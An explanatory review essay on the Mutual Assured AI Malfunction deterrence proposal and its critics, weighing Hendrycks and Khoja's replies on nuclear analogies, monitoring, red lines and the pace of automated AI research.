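# Critiques of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and Hendrycks's Replies

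## What the MAIM proposal says

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of deterrence between states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced it in March 2025 in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which gives every state a reason not to try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can still devastate the other after absorbing a first strike.

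Deterrence is one of three parts of the paper's strategy. The other two are nonproliferation (keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists) and competitiveness (such as making chips domestically and bringing AI into the armed forces). Most of the criticism has been about deterrence. Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the American policy research organisation RAND, explains why in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he calls MAIM the linchpin of the approach, the mechanism that has to hold off most of the risk.

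### From threat to restraint

The argument starts with a state that has no superintelligence and sees a rival building one. If the rival succeeds and keeps the system under control, it could develop weapons that nobody else can match, perhaps including missile defences or cyberweapons that could cancel out an opponent's nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the imbalance to the one between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put less weight on any particular weapon than on the leading state's ability to keep fielding new breakthroughs faster than others could answer them. Promises of good behaviour would not help much. In their example, Russia would not be reassured if the United States said its system was for peaceful use only.

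If the rival loses control of the system it has built, the system endangers everyone, including the rival's allies. A government that thinks talk of runaway AI is nonsense still has to worry that a rival will wield the technology competently. Trusting the rival's intentions doesn't remove the worry either, because its engineering could still fail.

Both fears are greatest in the case of an intelligence recursion, the paper's term for fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design the next generation. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace. In raw working time, they would equal a million human researchers. Research would not speed up a millionfold, since experiments would still need chips and time. But if the overall pace rose only tenfold, as in the paper's illustration, a decade of progress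 would fit into a year.

A recursion is dangerous to rivals because it could turn a small lead in time into a very large lead in capability. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* puts China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If the leader started a tenfold recursion and the follower did the same six months later, the leader would by then be five years of ordinary progress ahead. This gap in capability is what matters. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, points out that no capability threshold gives supremacy to whoever crosses it a week early. If China's systems always stayed nearly as good as America's, China would probably keep its standing. Loss of control also looks most likely during a recursion, because the AI systems would have wide licence to design their successors while humans checked little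 of the work.

AI companies expect something similar. Hendrycks and Khoja cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has written that a temporary lead could become durable once AI systems help make smarter AI systems. They also distinguish a recursion from the AI-assisted research that laboratories already do, in which people still direct the work.

Under the MAIM proposal, rivals could find and disrupt a project to build superintelligence. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja add that closing all these gaps in the near term would take significant time and effort and make the project much less competitive. Spying on such projects and preparing to disrupt them is also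 ordinary work for intelligence agencies and cyber commands, which could start without a theory of superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore concludes that a US government crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, would be a mistake, because rivals would easily find it and would not let it finish.

States that feel threatened and have the means to act will therefore threaten to disable the dangerous project. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the paper's authors, asks readers to suppose that Beijing had overtaken the American laboratories and to consider what Washington might reasonably do. In the last step, a leader who expects sabotage, or a war that grows out of it, decides that the race is not worth running, or at least avoids the kinds of research most likely to provoke an attack.

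Each step depends on the one before it, and the last two matter most. Delaney separates the claim that a threatened state would want to interfere from the claim that the leading state would give way, because they require different judgments. In his reconstruction, China first comes to expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone has superintelligence, then acts to prevent it, and then the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He casts the United States as the leader only for convenience, and notes that Russia may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage, since it has little hope of competing in AI.

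### Denial, punishment and the escalation ladder

Deterrence means making an action less attractive so that another party chooses not to take it. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis distinguishes two ways of doing this. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.) A state that fears an invasion of its ally can send the ally weapons so that the invasion would probably fail, which is deterrence by denial. Or it can threaten the invader with economic sanctions that would leave it worse off even if the invasion succeeded, which is deterrence by punishment.

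MAIM is mainly a form of deterrence by denial. A state that starts a destabilizing project is supposed to conclude that rivals will disable the project before it is finished. The paper calls such an attack a maiming attack, a term that covers everything from covert sabotage to a military strike.

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges these options as an escalation ladder, from least to most severe. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The MIRI essay observes that a state that attacks a rival's other assets has moved from denial to punishment, because the harm is no longer the loss of the AI project.

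Abecassis gives two reasons for having an escalation ladder. It offers the target a chance to back down before the damage becomes serious. It also lets an attacker who does not know how well the milder measures will work try them first and find out whether harsher ones are necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the ladder can also be used to communicate. If talks have failed to settle what each side will tolerate, an attacker can use early, limited sabotage to tell the rival that it has gone too far. This assumes that the rival would read the sabotage as a warning, and much of the later argument is about whether it would.

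The paper's main example of what would start the escalation is a recursion. Hendrycks has offered this as a red line, a threshold that triggers a response when a state crosses it. An appendix lists fully autonomous AI research as one of several "critical capabilities", along with highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will have to work to keep mutual vulnerability stable. States might attack too early, mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one, or read a limited act of sabotage as the start of a war. The paper proposes several measures to reduce these risks.

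Under the proposal, states should first make the ladder clear to one another, so that each knows which activities the others would consider intolerable and roughly how they would respond. They should also build large datacenters far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and put less pressure on the attacked state to escalate.

More strangely, the proposal recommends that states not bury, disperse or secure their AI projects so well that rivals can no longer reach them. Although defence normally looks peaceful, under MAIM this kind of hardening looks like preparation for a breakout, because a state whose project is beyond reach is no longer restrained by the threat of attack. Delaney, addressing readers who prefer MAIM to an American race, adds that a worried rival has less reason to turn to missiles if cyberattacks remain effective. Hendrycks and his co-authors do want protection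 against terrorists and disloyal insiders, but they consider security that could keep out a superpower extremely hard to achieve and much less important.

Transparency is meant to reduce mistakes by helping rivals tell a destabilizing project from a datacenter that merely runs a consumer chatbot. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage should give states the leverage to demand inspections, so that they need not rely on spies alone. Because no laboratory wants a foreign government to read its code, the paper suggests having an AI system examine the code and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". This was a proposal for research when the paper appeared, and the paper called for technical work to make it practical.

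These measures require different amounts of cooperation. A state can announce what it would not tolerate, or move its own datacenters, without anyone's agreement, but inspections require the rival's consent. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore say that MAIM comes in degrees. The minimal version needs no new treaty and relies on what each side can already see and sabotage. The more stable versions add enforcement and verification (agreed ways for states to check each other's compliance, such as inspections).

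They also intend the standoff to be temporary. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for generations, whereas they hope MAIM will hold off destabilizing projects "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify is stable. This makes the proposal easier to defend, but much then depends on the transition.

### A prediction or a recommendation?

The MAIM proposal makes a descriptive claim and a normative one. The descriptive claim is that MAIM is the default: states already have the motive and the means to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, so they will sabotage any such bid. The normative claim is that states should preserve this condition and make it more orderly. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred the two claims, and they assessed only the first.

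A commenter who defended the paper beneath their essay conceded that it "could have been clearer" on the point, and then separated its descriptive claim from its normative one. The descriptive claim is that AI development currently depends on huge concentrations of computing power, which states can watch and cripple, and have reasons to cripple. This might change if training came to need fewer chips or could use chips in scattered places, or if governments started to guard their projects properly. The normative claim is that states that value the standoff should then work to keep their projects vulnerable, for instance by agreeing to centralize computing power even when they no longer have to. The commenter thought that a state could impose some of these conditions alone, by threatening to maim any project that tried to build a large underground datacenter, while others would need consent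 on both sides.

In his review, Delaney read the original paper as defending both the prediction and the recommendation. That seems right, and it matters for judging the objections. Evidence that governments would never dare to attack a rival's datacenters counts against the prediction, while evidence that they would dare, and that war would follow, counts only against the recommendation.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also states that it does not advocate attacks. This is consistent with the rest of its argument, since a threat that deters never has to be carried out. But the disclaimer covers less than it may appear to, because deterrence requires a credible threat, and a state that follows the paper's advice will develop the ability to sabotage its rivals and let them know it. Hendrycks and Khoja go further in their reply, writing that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet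 of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation without human direction.

### The course of the debate

RAND published the first of the main critiques, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), on 13 March 2025, within days of the paper. It examined MAIM along with the rest of the strategy. Abecassis's essay appeared on 11 April 2025, in a series whose authors, MIRI notes, speak only for themselves. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers on 14 August, discussed the problem of monitoring a rival's progress. Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also published an essay later in 2025 than RAND's critique. It drew in part on RAND's points and focused on the comparison with nuclear weapons.

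Hendrycks answered these critics on 22 September 2025 with Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. Khoja had not co-written the original paper, and Hendrycks's two co-authors, Schmidt and Wang, did not sign the reply, so they are not committed to what it says. The reply came out in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and his centre funds. The same magazine had published Arnold's critique five weeks earlier.

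Delaney's review, dated 9 December 2025, presents the critics' arguments alongside the reply. In early 2026, Mazarr restated RAND's objections and proposed an alternative in which the great powers would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would make their own societies less vulnerable. His former co-author Karl Mueller moved in a similar direction that April. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) proposed deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, which is nearly the opposite of leaving it exposed.

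## Is MAIM like nuclear deterrence?

Strategists usually credit the nuclear peace between the great powers to second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If one state could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, each side would have a reason to attack first in a crisis, partly from fear that the other was about to. But if enough weapons would survive to destroy the attacker's cities, attacking first gains nothing. The Cold War superpowers therefore put missiles in submarines and reinforced silos, where an enemy could not be sure of destroying them, while their cities stayed exposed. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) requires both that enough weapons survive a first strike and that no defence can protect either side's population from retaliation.

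Wildeford and Delaney think a standoff over AI projects would lack most of what kept the nuclear standoff stable. They list seven features that make MAD work and say that MAIM lacks four of them. They find it unclear whether MAIM has the other three.

| What makes MAD work | Does MAIM have it? | Wildeford and Delaney's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line | No | A rival can advance in small steps, none of which clearly calls for a response |
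| States can see an attack coming | No | A state might hide or disperse its projects, and outsiders may misjudge what a system can do |
| Everyone knows who attacked | No | AI could imitate another country's methods, or attack with no clear operator |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Unclear | Nobody knows which defences future AI attacks could break |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Unclear | Sabotage might fail, and the victim could rebuild or move its datacenters |
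| Weapons do not launch themselves | Unclear | Advanced AI might escape human control |
| Both sides understand the situation | No | States do not yet think in terms of MAIM |

These entries do not count equally against MAIM. The danger of losing control over AI is part of the case for sabotage, and Wildeford and Delaney share that worry. Mutual understanding can also develop over time. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

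The commenter who defended the paper beneath the essay argues that attribution and surviving retaliation are on the list because of a misunderstanding. MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, by whatever means, but both entries seem to treat it as a promise that if your AI attacks me, mine will attack you. A missile strike on a datacenter is easy to attribute, and sabotaging a rival's project would not normally stop the rival from sabotaging yours. The commenter's reading fits the paper better. Wildeford and Delaney's example of the attribution problem is an autonomous swarm that nobody clearly operates, which would be a weapon made with AI rather than an attempt to disable an AI project.

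The same commenter conceded that MAIM is less stable than MAD, because states have a limited view of each other's work and cannot be sure that a maiming attack would succeed. The commenter thought neither problem was serious while laboratories had terrible security and there were few frontier datacenters, but that states would eventually have to deal with both.

### Preemption instead of retaliation

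Hendrycks and Khoja reject the comparison more broadly, calling the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and saying that the argument for MAIM rests on features particular to AI. MAD deters a state from attacking by threatening retaliation. Under MAIM, rivals disrupt a project before it succeeds, so they don't need forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. The deterred state also doesn't need to know who would be responsible, because it expects the same loss from a ruined training run whoever causes it. They also note that MAD has held even though events have strained its assumptions, including rational leaders and secure second strikes, and that MAIM has to last only for some years.

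In an AI Frontiers essay, Arnold had already accepted the main distinction, that retaliatory strikes are not MAIM's core mechanism, and criticised the proposal on other grounds.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right about retaliation, because MAIM does not rely on a second strike surviving. They are mostly right about attribution too, and poor attribution may even help their case. Karl Mueller of RAND writes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) that a state is very hard to deter with threats of retaliation if it expects its attack to stay secret. This suggests that a threat of covert sabotage would be easier to believe. However, attacks small enough to conceal may do less damage, and Mueller presumes that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously.

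Attribution also matters when a state means early sabotage as a warning, because a laboratory that doesn't know why its training run failed won't know it has been warned. A state will struggle to use sabotage as a warning while keeping it deniable.

The reply does not rebut the other points on the list. Vague red lines, poor visibility and doubtful success are problems for preemption at least as much as for retaliation, since a state that plans to preempt has to know when to act.

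### How much of MAD's record carries over

Calling the comparison "pedagogical" understates how much the original proposal relied on MAD. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* introduces MAIM as a regime "resembling" nuclear MAD, and a figure sets the two side by side. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* also described the dynamic as mirroring MAD.

The paper also cites a nuclear precedent for its recommendation that states leave their AI projects open to attack. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against missiles. The reasoning was that a state with strong defences might strike first and then intercept whatever missiles the other side had left to fire back. Defences could therefore make war more likely, and MAIM's advocates say the same of a bunker around a datacenter.

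The treaty supports only part of this. It kept cities exposed, but both superpowers went on protecting their missiles. MAIM exposes the AI project, which is more like a missile than a city because it is what the rival fears. A defender of MAIM could answer that an unfinished AI project cannot be used to strike back, so its owner feels no pressure to use it before losing it. That seems fair early in a project but is less convincing near the end, when a leader who expects an attack has a strong reason to hurry.

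Mueller argues that the United States remained vulnerable to nuclear attack far more because missile defence is physically difficult than because it wanted to be vulnerable. MAD survived the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 because no country could yet stop a large missile attack. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that datacenters are currently hard to protect, but if that changed, MAIM would require states to keep choosing to be vulnerable. That choice would not be simple to carry out because, as Mueller points out, the American AI industry is large, has many redundant parts and is mostly privately owned.

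If MAIM does not resemble nuclear deterrence, eighty years without nuclear war are not evidence that MAIM is stable. When Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAD survived imperfect conditions, they are still relying on that record, which is one of restraint under threat of retaliation.

A formal model shows how different the two situations can be. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In a prisoner's dilemma each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Here mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, yet the dominant equilibrium is for both states to sabotage each other. This supports the prediction that states will resort to sabotage. But the stable outcome under MAD is that nobody attacks, and in this model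 it is that both do. A single round has no room for warnings or reputations, which deterrence depends on, so the result does not refute MAIM. (Later versions of the model add repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes.)

MAD may also make MAIM unnecessary. Much of the fear behind MAIM is that superintelligence could neutralize a nuclear arsenal. The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume, thinks this unlikely for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outdo people across a broad range of tasks. An attacker would have to find and destroy well-run nuclear forces in one attempt, with no realistic way to test the plan, while the defender used decoys, moved launchers at random and kept control systems off any network. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs smuggled into ports or carried by undersea drones.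 Fearon concludes that states have less reason to take extreme measures out of fear that a rival will build AGI first.

His argument is about AGI, and Hendrycks would presumably say that superintelligence is different. Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts. If Chinese leaders think their deterrent is about to fail, they may attack even if Fearon is right.

### Preemptive or preventive

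Hendrycks and Khoja describe maiming as preemption, but the word has a narrower meaning in strategic studies. A state acts preemptively when it attacks an enemy who is about to strike. In a preventive attack, it tries to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous because it would rather fight now than from a weaker position later. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be lawful, while merely preventive war usually is not.

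By this standard, maiming is preventive. A state that finishes a superintelligence has gained the power to attack but has not attacked anyone, so its rivals would be acting against the shift in power. Mueller classes attacks on AI development as preventive, and so do Burdette and Demelash. Their paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examines whether AGI could tempt states into war. The original paper also classed maiming this way, using the phrase "preventive sabotage".

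Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, and that rivals would disrupt a project only when they saw it as an imminent threat. If an intelligence recursion could put the leader out of reach within months, rivals that waited for an actual attack would be too late to resist. This is a serious argument for acting early, but it is also the usual argument for preventive war, that a state should strike before it loses the chance. It makes maiming easier to justify, but maiming would still be preventive rather than preemptive.

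Their own example supports this. They compare MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". American aircraft had bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025, when Iran had no nuclear weapon. The example also leaves out the mutual part of MAIM, because Iran had no nuclear arsenal to deter the United States, whereas China and Russia each have one.

Iran does show that sabotage and air strikes can delay a nuclear programme for years, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to do. But years of sabotage did not persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium, and the pressure did not lead to a stable standoff. In February 2026, five months after the reply, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. In March, Iran bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

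### Protecting AI projects instead of exposing them

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. He argues that the Cold War superpowers avoided war with each other because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make readiness to strike first a standing policy. He admits that both superpowers explored first-strike weapons, but he thinks their leaders always recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile. Hendrycks and Khoja could accept most of this description, since they say themselves that MAIM does not work by retaliation, but they would then be giving up the feature that Mazarr thinks kept the peace.

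Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, tries to recover that feature. It has four elements:

- **Restraint.** The United States and China would formally pledge not to preempt each other's AI progress, and would cooperate on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- **Intelligence.** The United States would learn as much as it could about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and would watch for misuse and loss of control.
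- **Parity.** It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
- **Resilience.** It would hide, disperse, harden and duplicate its AI infrastructure, and prepare society more widely through better cybersecurity and disaster recovery.

Mazarr considers resilience most important. In his view, a victim should still have many ways to retaliate after an attack, so that no attacker could imagine getting away with one.

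The plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment offers anyone supremacy. Mazarr concedes that stability could break down if one side faced a profound threshold and the prospect of strategic defeat. An intelligence recursion might be such a threshold. A pledge of restraint would then do little to reassure the state that was behind, and hardened datacenters might not protect it from a rival years ahead. The plan's elements also conflict, since each state would try to see everything its rival was doing while concealing its own work.

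Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, is also inspired by the Cold War. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. They want the United States to have a more resilient AI industry and to develop ways of countering an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave leaders with as many long-term options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

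MAIM's advocates tell governments to leave AI projects within a rival's reach, while the RAND analysts recommend putting them out of reach. Both can appeal to the Cold War, because under MAD each side protected its missiles and left its cities exposed. Mueller acknowledges in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters a rival and the vulnerability that reassures it. He leans towards protection, partly because most measures that shield an AI industry add little to a state's ability to attack others.

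That is true of a reinforced datacenter on its own, but not if the system inside could give its owner control over everyone else. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much power superintelligence would bring, and how suddenly. Leaving projects exposed invites attacks for little benefit if Fearon and Mazarr are right, but hardening them removes the last check on the leader if Hendrycks is right about recursion.

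A rival might also misread the hardening of datacenters. Delaney lists hardened datacenters and training spread over many sites among the policies for people who want the United States to race ahead. Mazarr recommends much the same steps to promote stability. Chinese analysts watching the construction could not easily tell which purpose it served. They would have to rely on American pledges, and Mazarr himself says there is too little trust to rely on pledges alone.

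Protection also has practical limits. Mueller notes that a state pays for most of it in advance, and that an attacker can look for whatever remains unguarded. Some attacks on AI projects would also cost so little that they may be worth trying even if they will probably fail.

Hendrycks does not appear to have replied publicly to either proposal. The closest he has come is a warning, made with Khoja at the end of the 2025 reply, that an opaque, heavily hardened race would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. That warning applies to the concealment in Mazarr's plan, but less well to hardening paired with a pledge of restraint, or to a strategy described as not aiming to win.

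## Can states see a rival's progress and agree on a red line?

Even if a state leaves its datacenters open to attack, its rivals have to know when to strike. They may wreck a harmless project and start a conflict if they attack too early, or find the leading state too far ahead to stop if they wait too long. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that neither the United States nor China can watch the other's AI development closely enough to get the timing right. Abecassis adds in the MIRI essay that even a state with good intelligence on its rival needs something definite to look for.

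### What an outsider can observe

Chips, datacenters and total computing power are the easiest things for outsiders to count. Arnold considers them imperfect proxies for progress because better algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed the model with far less money and infrastructure than American companies were spending on frontier models, and its developers partly credited algorithmic design. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

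The example shows that counting chips can understate what a laboratory has achieved. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence recursion, which would need enough hardware to run thousands of AI researchers and their experiments. A foreign government could probably tell whether a rival owned that much hardware, but it would have more trouble telling how the hardware was being used, since the same chips can run automated research or a commercial chatbot.

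AI may also advance too quickly for rivals to detect. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days. Arnold doubts that spies or inspectors could work that fast. They would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several worksites, and more in Europe. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted inspections could help in "the far future", when development may be less centralized. Arnold replies that development is already decentralized, and that the inspection tools may not exist until AI has passed the critical thresholds.

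Spying to monitor a laboratory looks much like spying to steal from it, so a laboratory that finds an intruder in its network cannot easily tell which is happening. An intruder who reads a laboratory's messages to gauge its progress can also learn its methods. On the MAIM escalation ladder, reading a developer's messages is espionage, while stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is covert sabotage. The commenter who defended the paper beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay said that stealing weights is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the leader's advantage. Arnold adds that a state under observation might spread disinformation to look less advanced than it is.

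### False positives and false negatives

Arnold describes two mistakes that could follow. In the first, a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling high-end chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States activates its sabotage plans, and China may retaliate for what looks like an unprovoked attack. In the second, a false negative, American spy agencies fail to notice that China has adopted a powerful new model architecture. The United States does nothing, and China reaches superintelligence first.

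A state that acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer breakthroughs but mistakenly attack more cloud services. Better information would reduce both errors, though inspections would do more to prevent mistaken attacks. China could show inspectors that its new datacenters served ordinary customers, for example. But it would have little reason to show them an architecture that nobody abroad had heard of, and the inspectors would not know to ask about it.

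Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that MAIM can work under those conditions. MAIM depends on visibility in a way that an ordinary race does not, because a threat of sabotage deters a project only if its owner expects rivals to notice the project in time.

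### Seven conditions, and the three about red lines

Abecassis draws on earlier research on deterrence, including work by Mazarr, to list seven conditions for success:

1. The deterred state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its willingness to do so is credible.
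6. The threatened cost outweighs what the deterred state could gain.
7. The deterred state responds to costs and benefits.

He thinks MAIM's main weakness is that it lacks a clear line that states can monitor. He tests a line from a post on X in which Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Hendrycks wrote that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

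A government could announce this line in one sentence, so it comes closest to meeting the third condition. The first condition is harder to meet because of salami slicing, in which a state advances in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. Abecassis expects AI's help to AI researchers to increase smoothly. There may be no single day when assistance becomes automation, and a laboratory could get most of the benefit of automation while keeping a few people formally in charge.

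Monitoring is difficult because the red line is so close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist. Abecassis calls the gap between acceptable use and that advantage the "breakout" distance, and he thinks it is extremely short. A company may have good commercial reasons to let AI systems write software on their own, and it could turn the same systems to AI research without building anything visible by satellite. Rivals who waited for that switch would be reacting at the last possible moment.

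States could instead draw the line at the capabilities that make a recursion possible. But a model that is unusually good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, even if its developer didn't intend that, so this line would cover much ordinary progress. Developers also cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a finished model considerably through further training and better tools. A foreign government would therefore have to judge from a distance capabilities that the developers themselves are unsure of.

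Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt". They do not name the projections. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, partly supports this timeline. It mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months, but it does not say how long reaching superintelligence would take.

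Even if the reply is right, the time available to act depends on how quickly rivals notice. At the tenfold speed in the original paper's illustration, the leader would make two and a half years of ordinary progress while a rival took three months to detect a recursion, confirm it and decide what to do. That delay could still leave rivals time to act if the window is a few years long, but might not if it is only a few months.

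### Does espionage break the circle?

Abecassis argues that the paper's plan to win inspections by threatening sabotage is circular. A state can't make a credible threat unless it can monitor whether a rival has crossed the red line, and it can't monitor that without the inspections the threat is supposed to win. He thinks states could avoid this problem by threatening assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI. But he expects states to resist this kind of blackmail, and he would want anything they disclosed under it to be examined very closely.

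A state could also monitor a rival through espionage, which does not need the rival's consent. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible because the laboratories' security is lax. The original paper claims that an intelligence service could spy on most companies' AI projects with only an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Arnold also calls security at the biggest American laboratories "shockingly lax". A state could therefore base a rough threat on stolen information, then use that threat to ask for inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect verification to develop from deterrence in this way, since states will not readily accept inspectors without a strong reason.

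Logically, this resolves the circularity. Poor monitoring may even help at first, because a state that feared a mistaken attack would have a reason to open its harmless datacenters to inspectors. But a refusal would be weak evidence of dangerous work, since a laboratory might turn inspectors away only to protect trade secrets.

Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because they have close ties to the government and China puts fewer restrictions on domestic counterintelligence. American agencies can learn something from the models that Chinese companies release openly, but these reveal little about what a laboratory is still working on. At first, then, China could probably monitor an American recursion better than the United States could monitor a Chinese one.

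Nobody can say when the opening will close. It will last as long as laboratories remain easy to penetrate, and MAIM gives them another reason to improve their security. A government that learned a rival was using stolen messages to choose sabotage targets would want to secure those messages. Laboratories could probably do much of that sooner than they could bury a datacenter, even if they couldn't fully protect themselves from a superpower. Espionage will have served its purpose if states agree on inspections before security improves. Otherwise, Abecassis's objection will again apply fully, and states will have fewer ways around it.

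### Ambiguous lines or earlier lines

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence requires precise lines announced in advance. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive. No rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws also work with deliberately open terms such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not influence anyone, but they think states could start with a somewhat ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing dialogue.

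The comparison with cyberattacks leaves out the problem of observation. A government does not need spies to learn that its own power grid has failed. The ambiguity is about how much damage would bring a nuclear response, whereas with AI research a state may not know where the line is or whether its rival has done anything. The legal comparison also leaves this out, since courts decide what was reasonable after hearing evidence from both sides, and rival states have no such court. Dialogue could make a vague line clearer, but it would not show either side what was happening inside the other's laboratories.

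Abecassis would draw the red lines much earlier, at the fabrication of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power that frontier development needs. States can monitor factories and large datacenters far more easily than a research team's degree of autonomy. He admits that this would delay some of AI's benefits, since the aim would be to prevent advanced AI development rather than police it.

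Under his remedy, a strict limit on computing power, China's cloud build-out would cross the line whatever its purpose, so treating it as a violation would no longer be a mistake. That makes enforcement simpler, but states would have to threaten the ordinary services that Hendrycks and his co-authors want to spare. States would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved, as they did with DeepSeek-R1. Hendrycks and Khoja leave room for earlier lines if recursion proves too late a trigger, and they say their proposed transparency measures would help enforce those lines. This is a substantial concession, because it makes the fallback depend on inspections that states have yet to accept.

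### The recursion line in late 2026

Some of the best evidence on how far AI research has been automated comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Its estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

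A doubling of overall progress implies that individual researchers have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to be perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power does not change, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the figure to about ten, because new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. She calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic staff informally report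 a speedup of about twelve times.

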